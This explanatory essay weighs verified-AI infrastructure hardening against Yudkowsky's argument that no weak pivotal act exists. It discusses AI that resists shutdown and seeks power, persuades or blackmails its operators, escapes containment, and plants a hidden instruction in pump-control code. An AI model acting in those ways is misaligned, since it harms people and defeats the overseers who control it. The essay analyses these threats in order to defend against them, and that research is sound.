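# Securing Infrastructure with Verified AI and the Argument That No Weak Pivotal Act Suffices

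## What do the two sides propose, and where do they disagree?

Hardening infrastructure with verified AI is a proposal to limit the harm a hostile AI could do. Its supporters want AI systems to write the software that runs computers, power grids and biological laboratories, and to provide a mathematical proof that each piece meets a stated safety requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nothing an AI can do while it is still weak enough to be safe will stop somebody else from building an AI that destroys the world. If he is right, proving software correct won't stop that either.

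### The danger both sides have in mind

Both sides worry about misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything and pursues goals that conflict with human survival or control. "Misaligned" on its own often means something milder. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, applies the word to any AI system whose goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, so it could describe a badly trained customer-service bot.

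Such an AI could seek power over people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over people as a means to their objectives, if those objectives are wrong. MIRI's *The Problem* uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program that keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. An AI that pursued a goal in the wider world with the same persistence would treat a person trying to switch it off or change its goal as an obstacle.

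Estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has said 10 percent over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 percent on another, and some experts find a loss of control over AI implausible. The dispute over hardening infrastructure matters only if somebody could build a misaligned superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro, who propose hardening, and Yudkowsky all accept that this could happen.

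Two features make this risk worse than an ordinary engineering risk. The first is that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure that kills everyone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), Yudkowsky says that people must therefore get a dangerous AI right on the "first critical try". The second is the number of builders. Because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. He gives no derivation for those figures, but even without them, one careful developer is not enough if the next one is careless.

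### The hardening proposal

Hardening means changing a system so that attacks on it fail or do little damage. Much of it needs no mathematics. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to an AI model so that they could scan critical software for flaws and secure it. Work of this kind removes the flaws that defenders find but cannot show that none remain, and an attacker who searches better than the defenders can find and exploit the ones they missed.

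In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI discover useful methods, write them as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a requirement set by people. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Locks, drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI would each carry a gatekeeper, a component that allows an action only if a proof shows that it meets the requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and hazardous biological laboratories first, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They argue that such a system can be trusted against a superintelligence because no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do what a correct proof rules out.

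They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that asks an AI for a deadly virus. The molecule-designing AI would refuse any design without a proof of safety. If the group found another AI, the chips would not run it without a certificate, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. The plan is attractive because the attackers would have to get past every barrier. But it also demands a lot, because for each barrier somebody has to define exactly what "safe for humans" means for a molecule or a flight path.

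### The objection

Even if every bank, power station and laboratory in the participating countries ran on verified software, another company, or a group in a country that stayed out, would still have the chips and researchers to build a misaligned superintelligence. This is Yudkowsky's main objection to safe uses of AI in general. When people suggest using AI only for some harmless task, he replies that the task usually does nothing to stop a rival laboratory, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later.

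Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal includes prevention as well as protection. A chip that runs an AI only if it has a proof of safety protects the chip's owner and also keeps other people from running a dangerous AI. Tegmark and Omohundro say openly that control over chips could slow the most advanced AI development. They want the law to require such chips of every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, under worldwide standards. This part of the plan would answer Yudkowsky's objection if it worked, but it depends on governments and chipmakers agreeing, and better proofs will not produce that agreement. MIRI also wants governments to act, by halting development of the most advanced AI outright. The sharpest disagreement is therefore about protection, and how much proved infrastructure would help if somebody built a dangerous AI anyway.

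### What a proof covers and a test does not

Unlike testing, formal verification proves mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification (a written requirement) in every case.

A program stores eight temperature readings in adjacent memory slots numbered 0 to 7. When a user sends a whole number *i*, the program returns whatever is in slot *i*. Other data, perhaps a password, sits in the memory on either side, so the programmer adds a check that *i* < 8. A tester tries 0, 3, 7, 8 and 5,000, and the program correctly answers the first three requests and refuses the other two. Then an attacker sends −1. Since −1 is less than 8, it passes the check, and the program reads the memory just before slot 0. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes most security vulnerabilities to unintended mistakes in handling memory, like this one.

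Someone who verifies the program starts with a specification instead of a list of trial values:

*For every whole number i, if the program reads slot i, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 7.*

The program reads a slot only after the check has passed, so the proof has to derive both halves of the requirement from *i* < 8. The upper half follows because a whole number below 8 is at most 7. The lower half does not follow, so the proof fails exactly where the bug is. Once the programmer changes the check to "0 ≤ *i* and *i* < 8", both halves follow in one line. The proof then covers every whole number, including those no tester would think to try.

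A patient tester could perhaps try every possible input to a program that takes one small number, but real programs read whole files. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at specified entry points for any input under 64 megabytes, on a modelled machine. The number of different inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

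People can trust a proof written by an AI, even one whose goals are in doubt, if it passes a proof checker, a small trusted program that goes through the proof step by step and rejects it if any step fails. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker of only 300 lines that can handle proofs across all of mainstream mathematics. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model makes things up when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

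The checker cannot verify that the specification requires the right thing. The specification above requires only that the program stay inside its eight slots, so a program that refuses every request satisfies it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a checked proof holds only for its own model and specification. The model becomes a major issue for a physical system such as a power grid, where a proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings. If that description is wrong, the grid may still fail even if the proof is flawless.

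### What counts as a pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single large action that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He does not recommend this but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. The definition is deliberately strict. A cure for cancer would do enormous good, but it would not be pivotal because the next AI project would carry on as before.

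An AI is passively safe if its abilities are too limited for it to do harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is "very passively safe" but useless for a pivotal act. His opposite example is a nuclear core, which is safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown. A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that could be done with an AI too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky says there are none.

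Some writers use "pivotal" for harmful events too. Until late 2021, Yudkowsky's own definition covered anything that settles the long-run future for better or worse, including a hostile AI taking over the world. Here the word always refers to a change for the better.

The definition also specifies a "single action", which not everybody who wants a change that large accepts. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that humanity should make a pivotal change but should not try to get all of it from one person, institution or AI system. He says an institution's willingness to carry out a pivotal act has bad side effects, which could outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. A pivotal process is a change as large as a pivotal act that comes about through many steps and many institutions. Hardening looks more like a process than an act, since thousands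 of separate owners would have to replace their systems.

Verified AI also looks, at first sight, like a good place to search for the weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky says does not exist, because an AI that only writes proofs for a checker to inspect is about as well contained as a useful AI can be. People in MIRI's circle had considered an AI confined to proving theorems that people chose in advance. They saw no obvious way to save the world with it, but left open the possibility that somebody would find a clever use. Securing the world's infrastructure is a candidate for that use, and whether it succeeds depends on three questions.

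**Can proof secure critical systems?** Software is the easiest case, because a program is already an exact object. A power grid is harder because it also depends on transformers, weather and tired operators, and nobody has a complete mathematical description of what makes a molecule dangerous to people.

**Would secured systems hold against a superintelligence?** An attacker could get around the proofs even if every one were correct. A system's attack surface, meaning all the points where an adversary could act on it, includes the people who run it, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail them. In Yudkowsky's standard scenario, the AI orders proteins by email and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them, without breaking into any system.

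**Must the world prevent other dangerous AIs, or only survive them?** If prevention is necessary, then even perfect protection leaves the main task undone, and Yudkowsky's objection stands whatever the answers to the other two questions. But his case for prevention relies on the premise that people get no second try after the first serious failure. Infrastructure that kept a hostile AI from doing irreparable harm would make that premise false. People could then notice a failure and try again, and it would matter much less how many others could build such an AI.

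## Why does Yudkowsky say that no weak pivotal act exists?

Yudkowsky made his case in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he himself calls a poorly organised list of rants. The argument about weak pivotal acts runs through points 4 to 9 and point 11, with a good deal of repetition. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Soon after one developer becomes able to build an AI that could destroy the world, others become able to do it too, including some with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power.
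2. A developer who builds only a weak, safe AI does not stop the others.
3. Somebody therefore has to do something large enough to stop them, while few developers have such an AI.
4. Doing something that large takes an AI of great cognitive power.
5. An AI of that power is not passively safe, because it could kill everyone if its goals were wrong.

If all five steps hold, nobody can save the world with an AI that is safe only because it is weak. Developers would have to build an AI that could kill everyone and make sure that it doesn't. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success, since he would accept an AI that did the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His claim is about what people can manage in the time they have, and he says that none of this is impossible in principle. He thinks ordinary science could solve the problem given a hundred years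 and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky uses the opening steps to reject two popular suggestions. The first is that the leading developers agree not to build dangerous AI. He replies that this only postpones the deadline unless progress in both chips and software stops worldwide. The second is to use AI only for some harmless task. He gives his usual reply that rival developers would carry on regardless, and adds that some of these tasks turn out to require an AI that is not passively safe. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off.

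### Three conditions that no act meets together

The claim itself is in point 7. An act would be a weak pivotal act if it met three conditions:

- the AI that people use for it is passively safe;
- afterwards, no later AI destroys the world;
- people could not already do it without AI.

Yudkowsky says that no act meets all three. Acts that meet two are easy to find. The first and last examples in this table are his own.

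| Act | Is the AI passively safe? | Does the act stop every later AI from destroying the world? | Do people need AI for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 posts well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter, whatever the topic | Yes | No | Yes, on that scale |
| Every country halts AI development | Yes, since the act uses no AI | Yes, while the halt lasts | No |
| Nanomachines burn every GPU | No | Yes | Yes |

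Yudkowsky includes the condition that people need AI because, if an act needed no AI, people could carry it out today and would have no reason to wait. Much of his argument also depends on this condition. Anyone who wants to stop dangerous AI faces other developers who are about as capable and do not want to be stopped. If people cannot win that contest by themselves, Yudkowsky reasons, they must turn to an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do, and an AI like that is dangerous.

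But people can need AI for a task they already understand, because they don't have time to do it themselves. Proving software correct is largely a task of this kind. Engineers knew how to do it before Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries, but there were too few experts to do it widely. An AI doing such work has to be fast and cheap, and it doesn't have to be smarter than the people who check the results. This is a limited gap in Yudkowsky's reasoning. To count as a pivotal act, a million proofs would still have to stop later AIs from destroying the world, and the obstacle he has in mind is other people's opposition, which proofs don't remove.

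### What "burn all GPUs" measures

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs only to gauge how much power a pivotal act takes. He chose an example he can disown because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public will discuss seriously. He would not want an AI to do this one, because the nanomachines would have to find chips throughout a complicated world, which makes the task needlessly hard to control. He calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and points out that otherwise burning GPUs would be the smallest act that works and he could no longer say he was against it.

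Yudkowsky tests other people's safety proposals by asking how they would work on an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. He says many fail, either because the AI they describe could not do this or because the method would not control an AI that could. In point 11 he adds that developers train AI cheaply, over huge numbers of attempts, in settings where failure does no harm, but they could not make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs because people would notice. The AI would therefore have to carry its skill and good behaviour from safe training into an event unlike anything it had practised.

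Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs does not show that no weak pivotal act exists. Because burning all GPUs would be enough, the example sets an upper limit on the power needed, but ruling out weak acts requires a lower limit. His only support for a lower limit is his description of the example as a "mild" overestimate, and he gives no derivation for that. The smallest sufficient act might take nearly as much power as burning all GPUs, or far less.

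Whether weak pivotal acts exist also depends on the definition. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a shorter retelling, leaves out the GPU example because it might offend, and describes a pivotal act as one that significantly reduces existential risk. Under this looser definition, weak pivotal acts are easy to find, since using a modest AI to prevent one serious accident might qualify. Such examples would not contradict Yudkowsky, who means an act that removes the danger from every other developer.

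### How fast does dangerous ability spread?

Yudkowsky gives several deadlines in the same list. One is five more developers within two years, and elsewhere he writes that the next developer destroys the world after six months, a year or three years.

Several groups have measured how fast existing AI abilities spread, though nobody can measure this for an ability that no AI yet has. They compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from an open-weight model's release to that of the first public closed model with the same score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages the gap over several months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) separates benchmarks with public questions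 from those with private ones. Two other estimates cover only the ability to attack computer systems: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, overall score | 93 days (64 days when it came out) |
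| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, overall score | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
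| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack ability | 6 to 7 months |

All of these gaps are far shorter than two years, though they probably understate somewhat how far behind the followers are. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may be why the gap is wider on private benchmarks. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

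Cyberattack ability makes a good test case because it arrived suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in this ability that AISI had seen. In July the institute said that its estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models did not predict whether open-weight developers would match those jumps. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that one had. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Barry arrived at a similar delay for the same model. The ability is also cheap to use. In one of the tests collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3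 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

A developer can reach the leader's old level while still trailing the leader. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattack when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The old level is the one that matters for Yudkowsky's argument, because if some fixed level of ability is enough to destroy the world, the danger begins to spread when a second developer reaches it, however far ahead the first is by then.

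The data behind Epoch AI's estimate also allow a rough check on his number of developers. OpenAI's o3, which was among the strongest models available at its release in April 2025, scores about 147 on Epoch's index. Within twelve months, seven other developers had models that scored at least as high: xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and Zhipu AI. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a few of these models might actually fall just below o3. Even so, seven developers in one year is faster than his figure of five in two years.

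Yudkowsky's remark that GPUs are everywhere is less convincing. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A halt that covered those two countries would reach most of the hardware, so deciding not to build dangerous AI looks less hopeless than he suggests. His wider point about ever weaker developers is better supported. The capacity the world adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a batch of chips that made up 10 percent of one quarter's additions would make up 1.6 percent of the additions two years later. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one, and Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

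On this evidence, the first step of the argument is sound for the abilities AI has had so far, but it might still fail for the ability to destroy the world. A developer whose AI had that ability would have strong reasons to keep it private, and rivals then couldn't download it or study what it does. Early critics of the list also doubted that the sixth developer must be close behind the first. They argued that a hard insight that nobody leaked could give the leader a long head start, and that some developers are much more competent than others.

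AISI treats this gap of a few months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to secure their systems before everyone else has the same tools. That is enough time to fix many known flaws, but very little time to replace the software of a power grid.

### Preventing a dangerous AI, or preventing the destruction

In point 7, Yudkowsky states the goal of a pivotal act in two ways. He first asks for an act that would "prevent any other AGI from destroying the world". A few sentences later, when he explains why this takes so much power, he describes an act that "prevents any other AGI from coming into existence".

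Preventing other AGIs from existing is a different goal from preventing them from destroying the world. Achieving the first would achieve the second, but a dangerous AGI could also exist and fail to do irreparable harm. Similarly, a city can avoid burning down by stopping anyone from lighting a fire or by building in brick. Stopping every fire would take an enormous police force, but that doesn't show that building in brick is hard. Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that a pivotal act takes great power applies to keeping other AGIs from existing, but he draws a conclusion about every act that would keep them from destroying the world, including acts that don't prevent them from existing.

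Hardening belongs to the part that Yudkowsky skips. A verified bank or power station does nothing to stop a company on another continent from training a new model. At best, it reduces the harm the model could do once it existed. (Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking chips are the exception, since they are meant for prevention.) So hardening could be a weak pivotal act only under the opening wording of point 7.

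Yudkowsky can close this gap by adding the premise that no defence would hold against a misaligned superintelligence once it existed. He believes this, and offers his story about the AI that orders proteins by email as support. If the premise is true, preventing the destruction does require preventing the AI. But the premise needs separate evidence about biology, persuasion and computer security, which points 4 to 9 and point 11 don't provide. Someone who rejects it can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the power needed to stop other developers and still think a weak pivotal act might exist.

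### Why a single act?

In point 6 Yudkowsky moves from the need for a large task to the need for an AI that can do "some single very large thing". But a large effect doesn't by itself require a single act. Health workers eradicated smallpox through a vast number of separate, ordinary vaccinations. If many small steps can add up to a large enough change, each step may take only a weak AI, or no AI at all, and the need for a large effect wouldn't imply a need for great cognitive power either. Critch's idea of a pivotal process starts from this possibility.

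Yudkowsky could make two replies, both with some merit. First, he wants the act to happen while only one or a few developers have a dangerous AI. If others follow within months, a programme that takes thousands of institutions ten years will finish too late. The measured gaps between closed and open-weight models support this reply. Second, a developer who expects to profit from AI can resist by hiring lawyers or moving its operations abroad, whereas the smallpox virus could not deliberately resist eradication.

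Neither reply shows that the steps must come from one AI or one organisation. Limited time is a reason to prefer a fast method, but that method might be ten thousand copies of a modest proof-writing model working at once. Resistance matters most when the goal is to stop other people from building AI. A hospital that replaces its own software doesn't restrict an AI company, so the company has little reason to object. Hardening therefore avoids much of the opposition that Yudkowsky has in mind, but it leaves the company free to build what it likes.

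### Strong enough to help, weak enough to contain

The last step in the argument is that an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act is not passively safe. Yudkowsky's reason is that the abilities that let an AI perform the act also let it do other things. In point 8, he gives the example that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

Computer security supports his argument. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The same model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Proof-writing can also help both defenders and attackers. The proof about the temperature readings failed exactly where an attacker should aim.

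An AI that can attack computers, however, may be far from able to kill everyone. Anybody can download GLM-5.3, including people with bad intentions, and so far this has not destroyed the world. Present models can evidently do useful security work while being weak in Yudkowsky's sense, that is, too weak to destroy the world. Passive safety therefore does not look like the hard condition to meet for much of the hardening work, but it is much less clear whether that work would be enough.

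Some early readers of the list looked for an AI that was already better than people at some things but could still be kept in a box, cut off from the world except for its written answers. One proposal was to ask such an AI for a textbook on how to make AI safe, the sort that ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao might write in twenty years, and to have experts check every proof. People evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should surpass them at mathematics long before it could fool them. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, and the experts could wipe the AI's memory, ask for several textbooks and compare them.

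On Yudkowsky's definition a boxed AI of this kind is not passively safe, because the box protects people and the AI's weakness does not. That hardly damages the proposal, since a box that really worked would do just as well. The replies went after the box and the textbook instead:

- An AI able to design advanced nanotechnology would probably also be much better than people at hacking, and able to predict what its operators will do.
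- People are easy to fool, whatever evolution did for them, and talking an operator into opening the box may be much easier than working out how to make AI safe.
- Making AI safe consists mostly of understanding how agents behave and deceive, and only partly of proving hard theorems, so an AI that could write the textbook would have to understand deception.

The proposal's defenders answered that these abilities need not arrive together. Some excellent security researchers would make poor con artists, and an AI might be brilliant at nanotechnology and ordinary at everything else. One critic agreed that this was possible, but thought it would take close control over what the AI learned and how it worked inside, and that a box alone would be nowhere near safe enough.

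In point 10 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape just by producing output that people look at. This is a serious objection to the textbook, which experts would have to read, believe and act on. It has less force against an AI that writes proofs about software, because a proof checker judges the result and no person has to follow the reasoning. The reply that the real work isn't proving theorems also fails here, because much of the work of securing software is proving theorems. People would still have to write the specification and decide which programs to install, so the objection would apply again if the AI also advised them on those choices.

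### Does a failed search show that nothing exists?

In his most quoted sentence on the subject, Yudkowsky says that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists". He supports this with the general argument about power, which has the gaps already described, and with experience, saying in point 11 that such acts are unknown "and not for want of people looking for them".

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a weak pivotal act exists, and let *q* be the probability that people would have found it and said so in public if it did. After the search has failed, the probability that one exists is

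*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose someone starts at even odds, with *p* at 0.5. If the search was thorough and open, with *q* at 0.8, failure lowers the probability to 17 percent. If *q* was only 0.3, the probability falls only to 41 percent.

There are good reasons to put *q* on the low side. Yudkowsky says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of respectable discussion. One sympathetic commentator wrote that he would not publish an idea for an easier act if he thought it would work, so he did not take the silence as strong evidence. He added that people can think dangerous thoughts without help from AI and might find an act themselves. The searchers were also a small community with similar training, so they would tend to overlook the same things.

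The search for a weak pivotal act had failed by June 2022, when nobody had yet seen an AI prove security properties of more than a hundred software libraries. Anyone who considered verified infrastructure therefore had to imagine both the tool and its price. The failure is a sensible reason not to plan on finding a weak act, but it is weaker evidence against a particular candidate that the searchers could not have tried. Yudkowsky's general argument would still count against that candidate, but only if survival requires keeping every other developer from building a dangerous AI.

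## How would verified AI protect a system, and what does a proof leave out?

To see how people could rely on software written by an AI, imagine a town with a water tank 100 cm deep and a pump that raises the level by at most 5 cm a minute. Once a minute a program reads the level, in whole centimetres, and decides whether to run the pump until the next reading. The town needs a new program, and the best programmer it can find is an AI whose goals nobody can vouch for. On Tegmark and Omohundro's design, the work would go like this:

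1. People write an exact requirement and approve it: *the program runs the pump only if the level is 95 cm or lower.*
2. The AI searches for a program, and for a proof that the program meets the requirement.
3. A proof checker written by people accepts or rejects the proof.
4. The pump controller runs the program only if the checker has accepted the proof.

Suppose the AI submits a program that runs the pump only when the level is 90 cm or lower. The proof takes one line, since a level of at most 90 is also at most 95. Then suppose the AI adds a hidden instruction to run the pump at three in the morning on 1 March, whatever the level. A tester would almost certainly miss it. But this program breaks the requirement, so no valid proof exists, and any proof the AI submits must contain a faulty step. The checker rejects that step without knowing what the AI intended.

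All the hard work is in the second step, finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe this as a search through strings of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the length of the proof. They expect AI to do well at this search partly because it can split a proof into pieces. For example, a proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices is one of about 1.1 trillion candidates. If it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, the AI has to search only about 2.1 million.

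### Using the work of an AI that nobody trusts

A proof checker avoids part of Yudkowsky's "safe-but-useless" trade-off, because the town can use the program without trusting the AI that wrote it. Even if the AI were hostile and better at programming than any person, the program would still leave the pump off above 95 cm.

A hostile programmer can still do anything the requirement doesn't rule out. The AI could meet the requirement with a program that never runs the pump, so that the taps run dry, or with one that switches the pump on and off every other minute until the motor burns out. A hostile programmer looks for gaps that an honest engineer would fill with common sense, so people need a much more complete requirement for code from an untrusted AI than for code from a colleague.

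Running the AI also carries a risk that no proof about its output removes, because it might attack the computer it runs on or persuade a staff member to skip the check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests reducing this risk by training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it do nothing except exchange formal statements with theorem-proving software. Such an AI would know little about people and would have had no practice in influencing them. A general-purpose model such as Claude fits this description badly. A narrower prover would be easier to contain, but might be worse at guessing what old, undocumented code is meant to do.

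### Building the check into machines

Tegmark and Omohundro want the same arrangement in machines of every kind. They start from proof-carrying code, software that can produce a proof of its own compliance on demand. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from mistaking one kind of data for another. They add provably compliant hardware, such as a lock that opens only for the right key. A provable contract is a rule that such hardware checks before it acts, much as a "smart contract" on a blockchain releases a payment only when its conditions hold. A provable meta-contract specifies who may write or change the contracts.

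At the waterworks, the controller would be the hardware and the 95 cm limit would be the contract. A meta-contract might allow a new limit only after two thirds of the water board signed it with their cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that physically cannot breach a contract, whereas people keep ordinary contracts partly because they fear a court. A burglar who broke into the waterworks could not load his own program, because the controller would reject code without a proof.

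They expect that the code in these machines will usually not be a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, because a network's inner workings are too messy for proof. Instead, a network would discover a good method, and an AI would then rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that an AI able to put all its own knowledge into code may have to be an AGI already, which some researchers think is too late. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI analyze the trained network and work out what it does. This problem matters a great deal for making a chatbot provably safe but much less for hardening, since a pump controller or a program that opens files doesn't need a neural network.

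### From the program to the water

The requirement above concerns only the program, while the town cares about the water. To prove that the tank never overflows, somebody has to add some facts about it:

- the sensor reports the true level;
- the pump adds at most 5 cm a minute;
- nothing else adds water.

These facts give a short proof. Suppose the level is at most 100 cm now. If the program runs the pump, the level is at most 95 cm and rises by at most 5 cm. If the program leaves the pump off, the level does not rise. Either way, the level is still at most 100 cm a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

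The three facts are a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues make the world model central to a research programme they call guaranteed safe AI. The group of 17 includes Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A system qualifies as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a specification. The group ranks possible versions of the world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

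| Component | What it supplies | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What happens in the world after each output of the AI | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A simplified model that somebody has proved faithful to the laws of physics |
| Specification | Which outcomes are acceptable | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | A formal account of everything people might want, in every context |
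| Verifier | Evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

The guarantee is often a probability, because the world model itself may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

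(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The pump program makes 10,080 decisions in a week. If ε is one in ten thousand, the rule guarantees only about a 36 percent chance of a safe week. To guarantee 99 percent, ε has to be about one in a million. No proof supplies the value of ε, which has to come from measurement and experience. But measurement becomes a poor guide when somebody is attacking the system, because a sensor that fails by chance once in a million readings may fail every time once an attacker has learned what makes it fail.

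People are the hardest part of the world to model. In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, the world model can list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. If the list for the waterworks includes an operator who opens a hand valve when the tank is full, the proof fails, and the engineers learn that they have to lock the valve. The method is cautious, but if the list is long enough, no useful system will pass.

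Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to check for signs that its world model is wrong while it runs, such as two sensors in the tank disagreeing. Switching everything off isn't always safe, especially in a self-driving car at speed, so they want a simpler, trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They would also let operators approve an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop.

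Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made these ideas the basis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. The programme was to build a gatekeeper from three adapted versions of leading AI models. One would help experts write the world model and the specification, another would search for proofs that limit the probability of harm, and the third would train a neural network to do the job in a form that is easy to verify. Human experts would audit the world model, and the proof checker would itself be proven correct. So Dalrymple, unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, expects a neural network to be in control.

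He also settles for less than a strict proof. The revised thesis allows estimates that are certain to become accurate only if the computer runs forever, as long as the method also searches actively for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at level 7 on their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The word "guaranteed" therefore covers quite different degrees of assurance. The schedule is also a difficulty, because the thesis aims for a defence against rogue AI in less than 15 years, while open-weight developers have been catching up with the leaders in months.

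### If no proof exists, must there be a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, and they base this partly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Gödel proved that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it has a finite proof from those axioms. From this they argue that, since computers have a finite number of states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

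The first half of this is right for a finite machine with a complete description, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. The pump program has 101 possible readings and two pump states, on and off, so there are 202 combinations. Anyone can check them all, and either one breaks the requirement or the completed list of checks is a proof that none does.

Larger machines are finite too, but a gigabyte of memory has so many possible states that their number has about 2.4 billion digits, so a proof that lists them all is possible only in principle. A much shorter proof may exist, and engineers usually hope for one, but they can only observe that they haven't found it. If no proof existed, the system would have a flaw, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that a checker can always determine whether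 a program limited to a fixed number of steps is safe, but that any checker that is always right must take essentially that many steps for some program.

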